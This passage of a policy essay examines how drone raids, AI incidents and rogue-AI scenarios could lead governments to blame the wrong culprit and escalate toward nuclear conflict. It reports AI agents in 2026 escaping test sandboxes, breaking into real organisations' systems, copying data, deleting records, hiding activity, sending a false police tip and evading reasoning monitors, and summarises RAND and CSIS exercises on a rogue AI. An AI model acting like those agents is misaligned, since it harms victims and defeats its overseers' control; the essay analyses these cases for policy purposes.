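Moscow's reaction therefore seems to depend heavily on whom it blames. In June 2025 the SBU immediately claimed the raid and published video of it. Starchak asks how anyone would identify the organiser if nobody claimed such an attack. If an armed group burned the same bombers without claiming responsibility, Russian officials would probably suspect Ukraine first and soon after, more dangerously, the United States.

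### Whether an armed group could repeat the raid

Preparing the raid was harder than getting the drones. The SBU spent eighteen months on it, with a state's money, intelligence and people inside Russia, and still had mixed results. Janes and Liang (2025) report in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* that the SBU tried to attack five bases, but the munitions meant for one exploded on the way, and all the confirmed losses were at two others. The raid used 117 drones and destroyed twelve aircraft, about one for every ten drones.

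*Moving Targets* calls a similar operation "highly ambitious" for violent extremist groups, though it says every component is easy to obtain. In HSToday's *From Autonomy to Swarms*, Zachary Kallenborn and John Sullivan also think a non-state group would find it quite difficult to repeat the raid. Both articles say smaller attacks on softer targets are likely to come first. Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis are far ahead of most groups because they have Iranian drone technology and years of practice, but firing across a border is different from running a secret network deep inside a large country.

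A militia may have tried a cruder attack in Britain. On September 27, 2026 a farmer reported men acting suspiciously with several white vans near RAF Fairford, a base that American B-1B bombers had been using in the war with Iran (The Straits Times' *US charges three 'Iranian operatives' over UK airbase plot*). Police found petrol in the vans but no explosives, according to LBC's *Three Iran-backed agents charged in US over RAF Fairford*. In November American prosecutors charged three men, who they say worked for Iran's Revolutionary Guard and the Iraqi militia Kata'ib Hizballah. Iran denies involvement. The B-1B no longer has a nuclear role, so the alleged plot did not threaten nuclear forces. The plot failed, but the United States still withdrew all its bombers from the base.

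In some countries, an armed group could also have a serious effect by destroying fewer than a dozen aircraft. In 2011 a small team of Pakistani Taliban gunmen got into a naval air base in Karachi and destroyed two patrol aircraft without using drones. A few such losses would matter little to Russia, but during a confrontation they could matter a great deal to a government with only a handful of warning aircraft.

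### Unexplained drones over nuclear bases

Governments have had trouble even identifying who is flying drones over their bases. In November 2024 drones appeared over several British airfields used by the US Air Force, including one hosting American bombers. In late 2025 officials reported drones over Kleine Brogel in Belgium and Volkel in the Netherlands, where experts believe the United States stores nuclear bombs, and over Île Longue, where France bases its missile submarines. Dutch guards opened fire at Volkel but recovered no drone.

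The most serious reports come from Barksdale in Louisiana, a base for B-52 bombers that also helps command American nuclear forces. *'Multiple waves' of unauthorized drones recently spotted* (Margolin and Katersky, 2026) revealed a confidential briefing on drone flights there. According to the Washington Examiner's *Barksdale Air Force Base drone incursion*, the briefing described waves of 12 to 15 drones over sensitive parts of the base between March 9 and 15, 2026. The drones resisted jamming and did not transmit like commercial models. Because of the drones' lights, the briefing's writers thought the operators might be testing how the guards responded.

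Air Force Global Strike Command's official reply, *FACT CHECK*, is more restrained. It confirms several incursions and says that operations continued and the federal investigation is active. The Washington Times (2026) reported that officials believed the flights were criminal, without naming a suspect. Iran was an obvious suspect because the flights began nine days into the war with Iran, but timing had also made Iraq an obvious suspect in the 1998 intrusions.

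On November 13, 2026, drones appeared again over RAF Lakenheath, an American fighter base in eastern England where some analysts believe the United States now keeps nuclear bombs. WOKV's *Drone activity over US base in Britain prompts security response* says nothing was damaged. The Jerusalem Post's *RAF Lakenheath drone swarm repelled by US military counter-drone systems* says American equipment drove off about half a dozen drones and nobody recovered any. The British defence ministry called the incident resolved while it was still working with the Americans to find out what had happened.

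Some sightings may not have been drones. Danish police spent nine months investigating the sightings that closed Copenhagen Airport in September 2025. They closed the case in June 2026 without a suspect or proof that drones had been there, though they could not rule it out. A week earlier, the Danish armed forces had concluded that drones did fly over military sites in September, according to The Straits Times' *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026). None of these sites was a nuclear base, but if police in a country at peace could not tell after nine months whether drones had been present, officers at a missile base will not be able to tell within ten minutes.

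A drone that flies home leaves investigators only a few radar tracks and some witnesses, much less evidence than they usually have after a bombing. This has mattered little so far because the drones have done no damage. It would matter more if one exploded, because officials would then have to decide whether earlier flights had been reconnaissance and who had flown them.

### The losses that would frighten a nuclear state

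A country that also has nuclear missiles in silos and on submarines can tolerate the loss of bombers, though they are expensive. According to Missile Matters, an attack on a missile submarine in port would be much more serious, because submarines are the part of the arsenal that a country counts on to survive. Damage to warning radars or command links could be worse still, even though it destroys no warheads. Britain and France have far fewer warheads than Russia, but they could also withstand a raid on their bases, because each always keeps at least one missile submarine at sea, where small drones cannot reach it.

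A small arsenal on land is much more exposed. Suppose, as an illustration, that a country has 20 launchers and expects a rival's first strike to destroy each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

If an armed group has already destroyed ten of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65. The rival's chance of escaping retaliation altogether has nearly tripled, from 12 to 35 per cent. For a country with 500 launchers, losing ten would barely change the result. The rival can do this arithmetic too, so the victim has a new reason to fear the rival, even if the rival had nothing to do with the raid.

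Pakistan and North Korea are the clearest examples of this problem, though both have more than 20 launchers and move many of them around. After a raid, their commanders could protect their remaining weapons by dispersing missiles and fitting warheads. But those steps would loosen control over the weapons, and a rival watching by satellite might think the state was preparing to fire.

Shelters for aircraft avoid that trade-off because they protect a force without putting it on alert. Russia had discussed building them since 2022 but had none ready in June 2025. The reasons Starchak gives include bureaucracy, a wish to get bombers into the air quickly, and planners' assumption that fear of a nuclear response would keep anyone from attacking the bombers. Since the raid, Russia has relied mainly on distance to protect them, and Kristensen and colleagues find most of its Tu-95s at a single base.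 That keeps them farther from Ukraine but would make one successful attack there much more damaging. Britain's air force has started putting aircraft in hangars and hardened shelters overnight and plans to hang nets around the rest, according to press reports cited in Ya Libnan's *Iran War Updates* (2026).

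## AI systems that broke into real networks in 2026, and an AI-written false report

Someone was flying the drones over Barksdale, though officials have not said who. In 2026, by contrast, AI models broke into several organisations' computer systems although nobody had told them to. They did so while trying to complete tests or answer research questions that AI companies had given them. The AI companies usually took weeks or months to notice.

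OpenAI's case became public first, on July 21, when the company disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models had then entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents (AI models that carry out a task on their own) took part and tried to hide their activity, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had also stayed quiet for weeks about an earlier incident in which its agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board.

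### Hacking exercises that reached real companies

The Hugging Face disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. It had been giving Claude "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that built the exercises, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A second report in September added a fourth incident.

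| Claude model | Intrusion | Reaction to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records | Identified the company as real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Kept describing the internet as simulated and continued |
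| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually identified the target as real and stopped |

The fourth incident, involving Opus 4.6, happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. The other three happened in April or later. Anthropic found them on July 24, a day after it began reviewing about 141,000 test runs, and notified the victims three days later. Neither of the two organisations it could reach at first had noticed anything.

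In July Anthropic mostly blamed the faulty set-up, but by September it had concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing their task and had read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Mythos 5 had treated the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that someone had staged them. When researchers re-ran it from points in the middle of the attack, with stronger hints that the internet was real, it usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier claims about what the models had believed, because it had relied too heavily on their written reasoning.

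Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise, which makes these systems very different from the agent Panda imagines, which pays for its own computing. But Anthropic took about six weeks to revise its explanation, even though it had complete records of the models' actions and written reasoning. A victim would have had only the traces left on its own machines.

### A research question about skin medicines

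In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model wasn't supposed to be hacking, but when it had trouble finding the figures, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal belongs to Services Australia, a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

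| Australian date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The OpenAI agent enters the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion during a review of old test and training runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| September 11 | Services Australia's security staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a flaw |
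| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the intrusion |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the intrusion and another 29 to report it, and the Australian bureaucracy took nine more to tell the prime minister's office. OpenAI first told Services Australia by email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials (passwords and similar keys). By the end of September, the company said the model had retrieved credentials, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It had found no access to individual medical records. Its review also identified activity at three other Australian health and crime-statistics bodies, though the material taken from one of them appears to have been public. On October 2, OpenAI disclosed that a model had also obtained unpublished fire statistics from a parks agency in New South Wales.

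Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He also warned of legal consequences, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI agent allegedly hacks Australian government healthcare website*. Australia's signals intelligence agency joined a forensic investigation, and the government ordered a rapid review. *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the government backed the review's 18 recommendations in November. They include compulsory incident reports with deadlines and a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Australia treated the intrusion as a company's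 failure and sought to remedy it through regulation.

OpenAI apologised, cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned and paused some training of its most capable models.

### Meta, Google and a false tip to the police

Two other large developers had similar incidents. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, according to CNN. Google's Gemini got into several systems by guessing login details, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. The Indian Express reported that three companies were affected by Gemini's intrusions.

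On October 9 Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and ordinary internal work. In most of these cases Claude had worked around a restriction. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a page about unsolved murders on their website. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two months it took Anthropic to detect and report the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

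The tip did no apparent harm, but it is relevant here because the model sent it through a form that anyone can use, without breaking into any system. Many governments have similar channels for reporting suspicious ships, aircraft or people, and during a crisis staff would be less inclined to dismiss an alarming report.

### The same intrusion in a crisis

None of these incidents brought two states near a conflict. The networks were civilian, the damage was small, and the developers eventually admitted responsibility. Australia is also an American ally and has no nuclear weapons. Alpert notes in *What if an AI system started a war that no one wanted?* that the Australian story broke on the second day of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, and argues that it raised the prospect of hostile acts with no political decision behind them.

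Suppose instead that an American company's model, while researching shipping, had entered a Chinese navy supply system during a confrontation over Taiwan. Chinese investigators would find that the intruder had run commands, copied internal files and left a small test file on the server, as the model did in Australia. A spy preparing a later attack might leave the same evidence. The investigators might correctly trace the intrusion to an American company's computers, and their leaders would then probably conclude that the American government had ordered it. Few officials would consider in time that the model had acted without orders.

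Beijing could ask Washington about it, perhaps through the channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed in September. American officials would deny any involvement in good faith. The company might not find the intrusion in its records until weeks later, and the denial would then look like a lie. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 lasted less than four days, much shorter than OpenAI's 54.

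A company can search much faster when it knows what to look for. Anthropic found three intrusions in a day, but the same search missed the one from January. If the January victim had asked in July whether a Claude model was responsible, Anthropic might have checked, found nothing and said no. It later searched about 481 million transcripts to be more certain. Software that monitors the models as they work should shorten these delays, and Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably detect this behaviour. Another of its monitors, which checks the models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning described the targets as simulated.

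An intrusion into a supply system would still be unlikely to lead to a nuclear launch, because Chinese leaders would also have to believe that missiles were likely to follow, as with the blackout in the earlier calculation. They would be much more likely to retaliate with a cyberattack or raise their alert level, and the danger would then come from the American response. An intrusion by the model into an early-warning network would be more serious, because the victim could not wait calmly for an explanation while it doubted its radar data. Nothing disclosed in 2026 involved such a network.

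Many victims will also never notice an intrusion. Services Australia learned of the intrusion from an email. An undetected intrusion cannot frighten anyone, so the danger comes when someone discovers it, possibly months later. Acton's example of technicians who find Chinese spying software during a confrontation with Russia applies equally if the software came from a forgotten test run.

### The Chinese ship

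In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated through the American military. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. The false alarm began with one of the military's own analysts. CNN published the story on September 18 as *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

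The military's special operations headquarters for the Pacific had information about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered this into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable. The format therefore made it harder to see that the answer came from a chatbot.

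Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. The published accounts do not explain why they looked. A rule may have required the check, in which case the system worked, though very late. But if someone merely had a doubt, the next false report might get through. Officials familiar with these tools told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking information produced by AI, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

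CNN had four sources for the planned interception, but only two each for the boarding party and the aircraft already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The claim that the false report "almost started a war" comes from one anonymous source.

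That source may have overstated the risk. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks, and inspectors in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious but did not retaliate with force. An armed boarding during a war would have been more provocative than an inspection that China had accepted, especially if someone had died. Even then, the two governments would have had several chances to stop before a nuclear threat became plausible.

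Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the case deserves far more attention than speculation about machines with bad intentions, because humans were supervising the software throughout. He is right that it came closer to a clash between nuclear powers than any of the intrusions did. The two problems can also combine. The chatbot drew partly on public information, so an outsider who wanted to provoke an interception could try to plant false material where such a tool would find it, without breaking into any military network. The state's own analyst would then put that material into the official format.

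A cargo ship takes days to reach port, so officials could have postponed the boarding for another check with little harm. If a similar error concerned missile launchers leaving their garrisons, they could not wait a day to decide. In 2008 Indian staff stopped a hoax caller by ringing back the office he claimed to represent. For the ship, the equivalent would have been to ask the people in Hawaii who held the manifest what was on it.

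### Five outages in a week

Leaders can also suspect an attack when there hasn't been one. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, separate failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. A network fault at the aviation regulator then caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that a cyberattack caused the failures or that they were connected. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

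Independent failures cluster more often than people expect. Suppose, as an illustration, that failures of this size happen independently, on average once a week. Under a Poisson distribution, the chance of five or more in any given week is about 0.4 per cent. The chance of at least one such week is about 17 per cent over a year and 61 per cent over five years.

What officials should conclude from the five failures depends on whether they happen in a quiet week or during a confrontation. Suppose a large cyberattack would produce a cluster like this half the time. In a quiet week, officials might put the chance of such an attack at one in 10,000 before anything fails. Bayes' rule then gives about a 1 per cent chance that the five failures are an attack. If a confrontation with Russia or China had already raised the starting estimate to one in 100, the same failures would raise it to 58 per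 cent.

That calculation gives too high an estimate if the failures share an innocent cause. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the agency's rush to repair software flaws that AI had discovered, and many organisations were making similar repairs at the time. Hurried repairs can cause failures, and if they raise the chance of an innocent cluster from 0.4 to 5 per cent, the estimate for the crisis week falls from 58 to about 9 per cent. Officials would have to know about the repairs to make that correction. They might also order more repairs as soon as a crisis began, causing some of the failures that alarmed them.

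In November, officials could investigate without a rival's forces on alert. Their finding also shows that people can attribute an incident to AI with little evidence. In this case AI was involved indirectly, because it had uncovered the flaws, but nobody had used it to attack anything.

### What small groups gain from AI

The models in these incidents belonged to companies with enormous resources, but some of the same abilities are becoming available to gangs and armed groups. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), Michael Sulmeyer's paper for RAND, an American research institute, gives a useful way to judge how much that matters. Sulmeyer observes that people have called cyber weapons strategic for years, yet attackers have almost always used them for limited, tactical purposes. He gives three reasons: attackers struggle to predict what an operation will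 do, complicated secrecy rules get in their way, and they cannot assemble enough experts to mount sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

Sulmeyer thinks the shortage of experts has done the most to prevent strategic effects, and he argues that AI will mainly relieve that shortage. The 2026 incidents support his argument. Each Claude intrusion was the work of one copy of a model running for roughly 10 to 34 hours. A handful of people who could run hundreds of copies would have a workforce that only a few governments could once afford.

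His paper is about cyber operations by states. Secrecy rules matter much less to a criminal gang, so it gains little if AI makes them easier to handle. But a gang would still have difficulty predicting an attack's effects. To black out a city for a week, it has to know how the grid's operators will respond and how quickly they can restore power, and it cannot learn all of this by breaking in. The attack might fail completely or spread much further than intended. That uncertainty gives an extortionist a reason to be careful, but it may not deter a group that only wants two governments to fear each other.

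Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, thinks people have misread the 2026 intrusions, which he sees as failures to contain a test. He thinks the ordinary security measures of the past thirty years still determine whether an attacker gets in. Much of the evidence supports him. The Claude models relied on weak passwords and other well-known openings. The package that Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour before the software registry's security systems removed it, and one of the Australian agencies blocked attempts to get past its access controls. The Claude models were also running without the protections that Anthropic puts on its public products. Anthropic says those protections would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. A small group would have to get around them or use a model that lacks them.

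The Hugging Face case fits McKerchar's argument less well, because OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw that no defender knew about. Basic precautions also protect only the organisations that take them, and an attacker with cheap AI labour can try thousands of targets until it finds one that hasn't taken them. The research model did this when it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

The evidence so far suggests that AI makes it much easier for small groups to break into ordinary, badly defended networks, but helps them much less to cause lasting national damage or reach nuclear command and control. That is reassuring about a direct threat to nuclear forces, but less so about the risk of a government blaming the wrong culprit, because intruders can alarm a government without doing lasting damage, as the teenagers did in 1998.

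## Two RAND studies of a rogue AI attack: a crisis exercise and the nuclear option

None of the AI systems that broke into real networks in 2026 killed anyone, so the best evidence of how leaders might respond to a deadly AI attack comes from exercises with fictional ones. RAND published one such exercise in October 2025. In November, it released a study of whether nuclear weapons could disable a rogue AI that had spread around the world.

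### Twenty-six dead in Los Angeles

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which they ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The first run had 12 analysts and two officials, while the fourth had 11 officials and no analysts.

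In the first turn, the players learned that someone had attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants across the United States. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, as many as the gunmen killed at Pahalgam. Intelligence agencies reported similar attacks around the world but could not say who was responsible.

In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals. A week is an optimistic assumption for attribution, since OpenAI needed up to 54 days to find its own model's intrusion in Australia.

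### Confronting China or working with it

In all four runs the players argued about whether China was behind the attack. If it was, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, particularly in the Taiwan Strait. If the attackers were terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that ideally included China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's help quickly, to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

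The players could not do all of this at once. Smith and colleagues point out that it would be very difficult to mobilise rapidly against China near Taiwan while also asking it for close cooperation against an AI. Blaming the wrong culprit would therefore do more harm here than in the earlier cases. If American leaders had attacked Iraq over the 1998 intrusions, they would have punished an innocent country, but the teenagers behind them would not have become more dangerous. Confronting an innocent China over a rogue AI would drive away the most useful partner while the AI kept spreading.

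Chinese leaders, whom nobody played in the exercise, would face the same choice. If the attacks had also hit Chinese cities, those leaders would be asking whether the United States was responsible, and American forces moving towards Taiwan would seem to confirm that it was.

The players in every run also wanted to know what else the attacker might do in the coming days. They said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive steps that were themselves disruptive. Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how this pressure works. Suppose that the president puts the chance of China's guilt at 0.8. Confronting an innocent China would cost 100, and seeking help from a guilty one would cost 40. The expected costs of acting at once are

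confront: 0.2 × 100 = 20

cooperate: 0.8 × 40 = 32

Confrontation is therefore the better immediate choice. Waiting a week for a definite answer would avoid both mistakes but leave the country exposed to more attacks. If the attacks do 4 units of harm a day, the week adds 28, and the president does better to confront China now, despite a one-in-five chance of being wrong. At 2 units a day, the week adds 14, and waiting is better.

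The players listed several measures that they thought were right whoever was guilty:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military systems, including command and communications
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

These measures would reduce the damage from another attack, so waiting for investigators to finish would be less risky. However, a rival that sees American commanders disconnecting networks and switching to protected communications might think the United States is preparing for war.

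The players doubted that the government could carry out much of this. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, and private companies own most of the machines they wanted to switch off. They also asked for ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis. This is hard to do while asking China for help, because forces sent to the Pacific as a warning look much like forces sent to attack.

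The researchers ran one scenario only four times, a small sample, and made small changes between runs. They drew their findings from notes on the discussions and did not report votes, so it is unclear how many players would have confronted China. All the players represented American officials. The exercise is useful evidence of what officials would ask and where their plans would conflict, but it did not test nuclear decisions, so we can't use it to estimate how likely they would be to use nuclear weapons.

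CSIS has since tried using an AI agent as the missing opponent. In July 2026, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent played Beijing against members of Congress in a game about Taiwan. Its developers had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The agent disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days, then shifted to logistics software the Americans had left undefended. CSIS suggests the same method could simulate non-state attackers. But an agent trained to plan a cyber campaign is weak evidence of how frightened Chinese leaders would behave if their own cities were under attack and they suspected Washington.

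### Three games with a state to blame

Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri ran three comparable games for CSIS, which published the results in September 2025 as part of *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*. The players again formed a Principals Committee and had to respond to a deadly cyberattack on the United States. Each game was set in 2027, during a foreign crisis involving the state suspected of the attack. At the end, the researchers asked, "Are we at war?"

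| Suspected state | Attack | Deaths | Evidence against that state | Players who answered yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | A winter blackout in major cities | A few, all indirect | Two security firms disagree, and the intelligence agencies have no assessment | 6 of 10 |
| China | Poisoned tap water in Chicago, during a blockade of Taiwan | Tens | The intelligence agencies blame a China-based group with low confidence | 9 of 11 |
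| Iran | A breach of the Hoover Dam | Thousands | The intelligence agencies blame Iran with high confidence | 8 of 9 |

In the Iran game, the players quickly called for military strikes, and some discussed overthrowing the government. They were much more cautious about Russia and China, and several spoke of avoiding a third world war. One player complained that "we are not sure who to impose costs against". Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons probably explain part of this caution. But the Iran scenario also had the most deaths and the firmest attribution, so we can't tell from the games how much each of the three factors mattered.

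Before the discussion, the players had also filled in worksheets, choosing responses of different strengths. In these, Harding and her colleagues found only one statistically significant difference in the overall strength of non-cyber responses: players responded more strongly to Iran than to Russia. The evidence that a high death toll leads to a stronger military response is therefore weaker than the discussions suggest.

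The Russia game comes closest to an attack by a non-state actor. One security firm blamed the Russian government, while the other thought activist hackers, possibly based in Romania, were responsible. Six of the ten players still said the United States was at war with Russia, and one thought the government should "be willing to jump the gun" in blaming Moscow publicly. Others wanted to leave room to back down in case the attackers turned out to be criminals. Even the players who thought they were at war were not necessarily ready to fight, since the average military response on the worksheets was to move more forces into the region.

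The players in the China game mostly treated the poisoned water as one part of a Chinese campaign, although the evidence that China was responsible was weak. The transcript contains the word "Taiwan" 50 times and "Chicago" 11 times. If a gang or a rogue AI had attacked Chicago that week, American officials would probably have seen that as part of the Chinese campaign too.

Most players in all three CSIS games said the attacker's intent did not matter, but RAND's players wanted a way to tell an accidental attack by an AI agent from a deliberate one. The difference is understandable, because the CSIS scenarios gave players a hostile government to suspect. If the attacker might be an AI that escaped from a company's control, leaders need to know whether any government intended the attack before deciding whom, if anyone, to punish.

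CSIS's Emily Harding has since recommended a policy that would make this problem worse. In testimony to Congress in January 2026, *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity Targeting the Homeland*, she proposed that the United States announce it will assume any cyberattack on critical infrastructure has destructive intent. She said a proportional response would be severe and would probably include economic or military measures.

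This might deter a government that relies on ambiguity to avoid punishment. But if a model from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American power company while pursuing an unrelated task, China could face military retaliation for an attack that its leaders had not ordered and might not know about. Harding says that Washington must still distinguish crime from hostile action by states, but her games show how difficult that can be in the first days.

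### Nuclear explosions as a weapon against software

Once RAND's players knew they faced a rogue AI, they wanted to attack it but were unsure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics with a burst of radio energy. The published account does not specify which kind of pulse weapon the players meant. Some are small and non-nuclear, but affecting whole countries would require a nuclear explosion at high altitude.

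Michael Vermeer, who also worked on the exercise, examined that possibility in a separate paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). He considers only an extreme case, in which an AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe to humanity and to the survival of the American government. He covers only methods that the United States could use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Besides nuclear explosions, he looks at shutting down the internet and releasing other AI programs to fight the rogue one.

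A nuclear attack on a rogue AI would be unusual. The AI might have no base to strike, so the United States would instead try to destroy the computers the AI could run on. Many of those computers would be in countries whose governments had nothing to do with the AI.

Radiation from the explosion would knock electrons out of air molecules in the upper atmosphere. The Earth's magnetic field would bend the electrons' paths, and they would emit a powerful pulse of radio energy. The fastest part of the pulse, called E1, creates high voltages in wires and other conductors. Vermeer takes most of his figures for this effect from *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010). The standard estimate of the peak field strength is 50,000 volts per metre. That would put 500 volts on a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components.

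A larger bomb would not help much, because above a certain size the field stops growing. Buildings also weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows reduce it about tenfold, which would leave roughly 50 volts on the same antenna. Vermeer thinks the design of large data centres, which would be among the main targets, may protect them especially well. He also argues that only a real explosion would show how much equipment would fail.

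In 1962, the United States tested a nuclear weapon 400 km above the Pacific. The electromagnetic pulse put out some of the street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away, but most of the islands' electrical equipment kept working. Modern electronics are more delicate, so the test is only a rough guide to the effects of a similar explosion today.

### How many explosions it would take

The pulse travels in straight lines, so an explosion affects only the part of the Earth that is within sight of it. If R is the Earth's radius and h is the height of the explosion, then

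distance to the horizon = R × arccos(R / (R + h))

share of the Earth's surface in sight = h / (2(R + h))

With Earth's radius R at 6,371 km and the explosion's height h at 400 km, the horizon is about 2,200 km away along the ground. *A Nominal Set of High Altitude EMP Environments* (1987) gives the same figure. The share of Earth's surface in sight of the explosion is 400/13,542, or about 3 per cent, so it would take at least 34 explosions for the pulse to reach every point on Earth. The circular areas they reach would have to overlap to leave no gaps, which raises the minimum above 40.

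But a pulse can reach a computer without damaging it. According to The Space Review, the field from a large weapon falls to roughly half its peak strength near the edge of the exposed area. The number of explosions therefore depends mainly on how strong a field the attacker needs.

According to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, an explosion at an altitude of 125 miles (200 km) would affect about three million square miles, roughly the area of the contiguous United States. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to expose the same area to a field above 75 per cent of the peak. The field reaches its peak on the ground only if the weapon explodes below about 100 km, and each explosion at that height produces such a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres.

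| Aim | Explosions needed |
|---|---|
| Reach every point on Earth from 400 km, at any strength | At least 34, and more than 40 with overlap |
| Strong field across the contiguous United States | 50 to 100 |
| Strong field across a tenth of the world's land | About 150 |
| Strong field across all the world's land | About 1,500 |

The last row extends Vermeer's figure for a tenth of the land to all of it. The total is not far below the 1,796 strategic warheads Russia has deployed. These numbers are rough because Vermeer read the area of strong field from a chart, but even if they are far off, a worldwide attack would still need hundreds of weapons.

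The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because each one ionises the air and weakens the next pulse until the atmosphere recovers. Nobody knows how long the gaps would need to be. A slow series would give the AI time to adapt and other nuclear powers more time to decide that they were under attack.

### The damage to people

Blast and heat from an explosion at 400 km would not reach the ground, so most of the harm would come from losing electricity and communications. A slower part of the pulse, called E3, can cause catastrophic damage to power transmission and distribution equipment. In CSIS's Russia game, several days without power in winter left homes unheated, overcrowded hospitals and slowed ambulances, and a few people died. A nuclear attack on a rogue AI could cause such outages in many countries at once, while also damaging the telephones and computers needed for repairs.

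EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, is less pessimistic. Its three-year study found that an explosion could collapse the grid across a region, but did not support predictions of a nationwide blackout lasting months or years, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. The study did not examine damage to power stations, local distribution lines or customers' equipment, and its findings are hard to apply to an attack with dozens or hundreds of weapons.

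If EPRI is right, the attack would also be less useful, because engineers could restore the grid in days and it would soon be supplying the AI's data centres again. Vermeer argues that the attack makes sense only if it damages the AI's ability to threaten people more than people's ability to fight back. An AI with backup copies and shielded robots might recover sooner than a society without power or telephones.

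### What other nuclear powers would see

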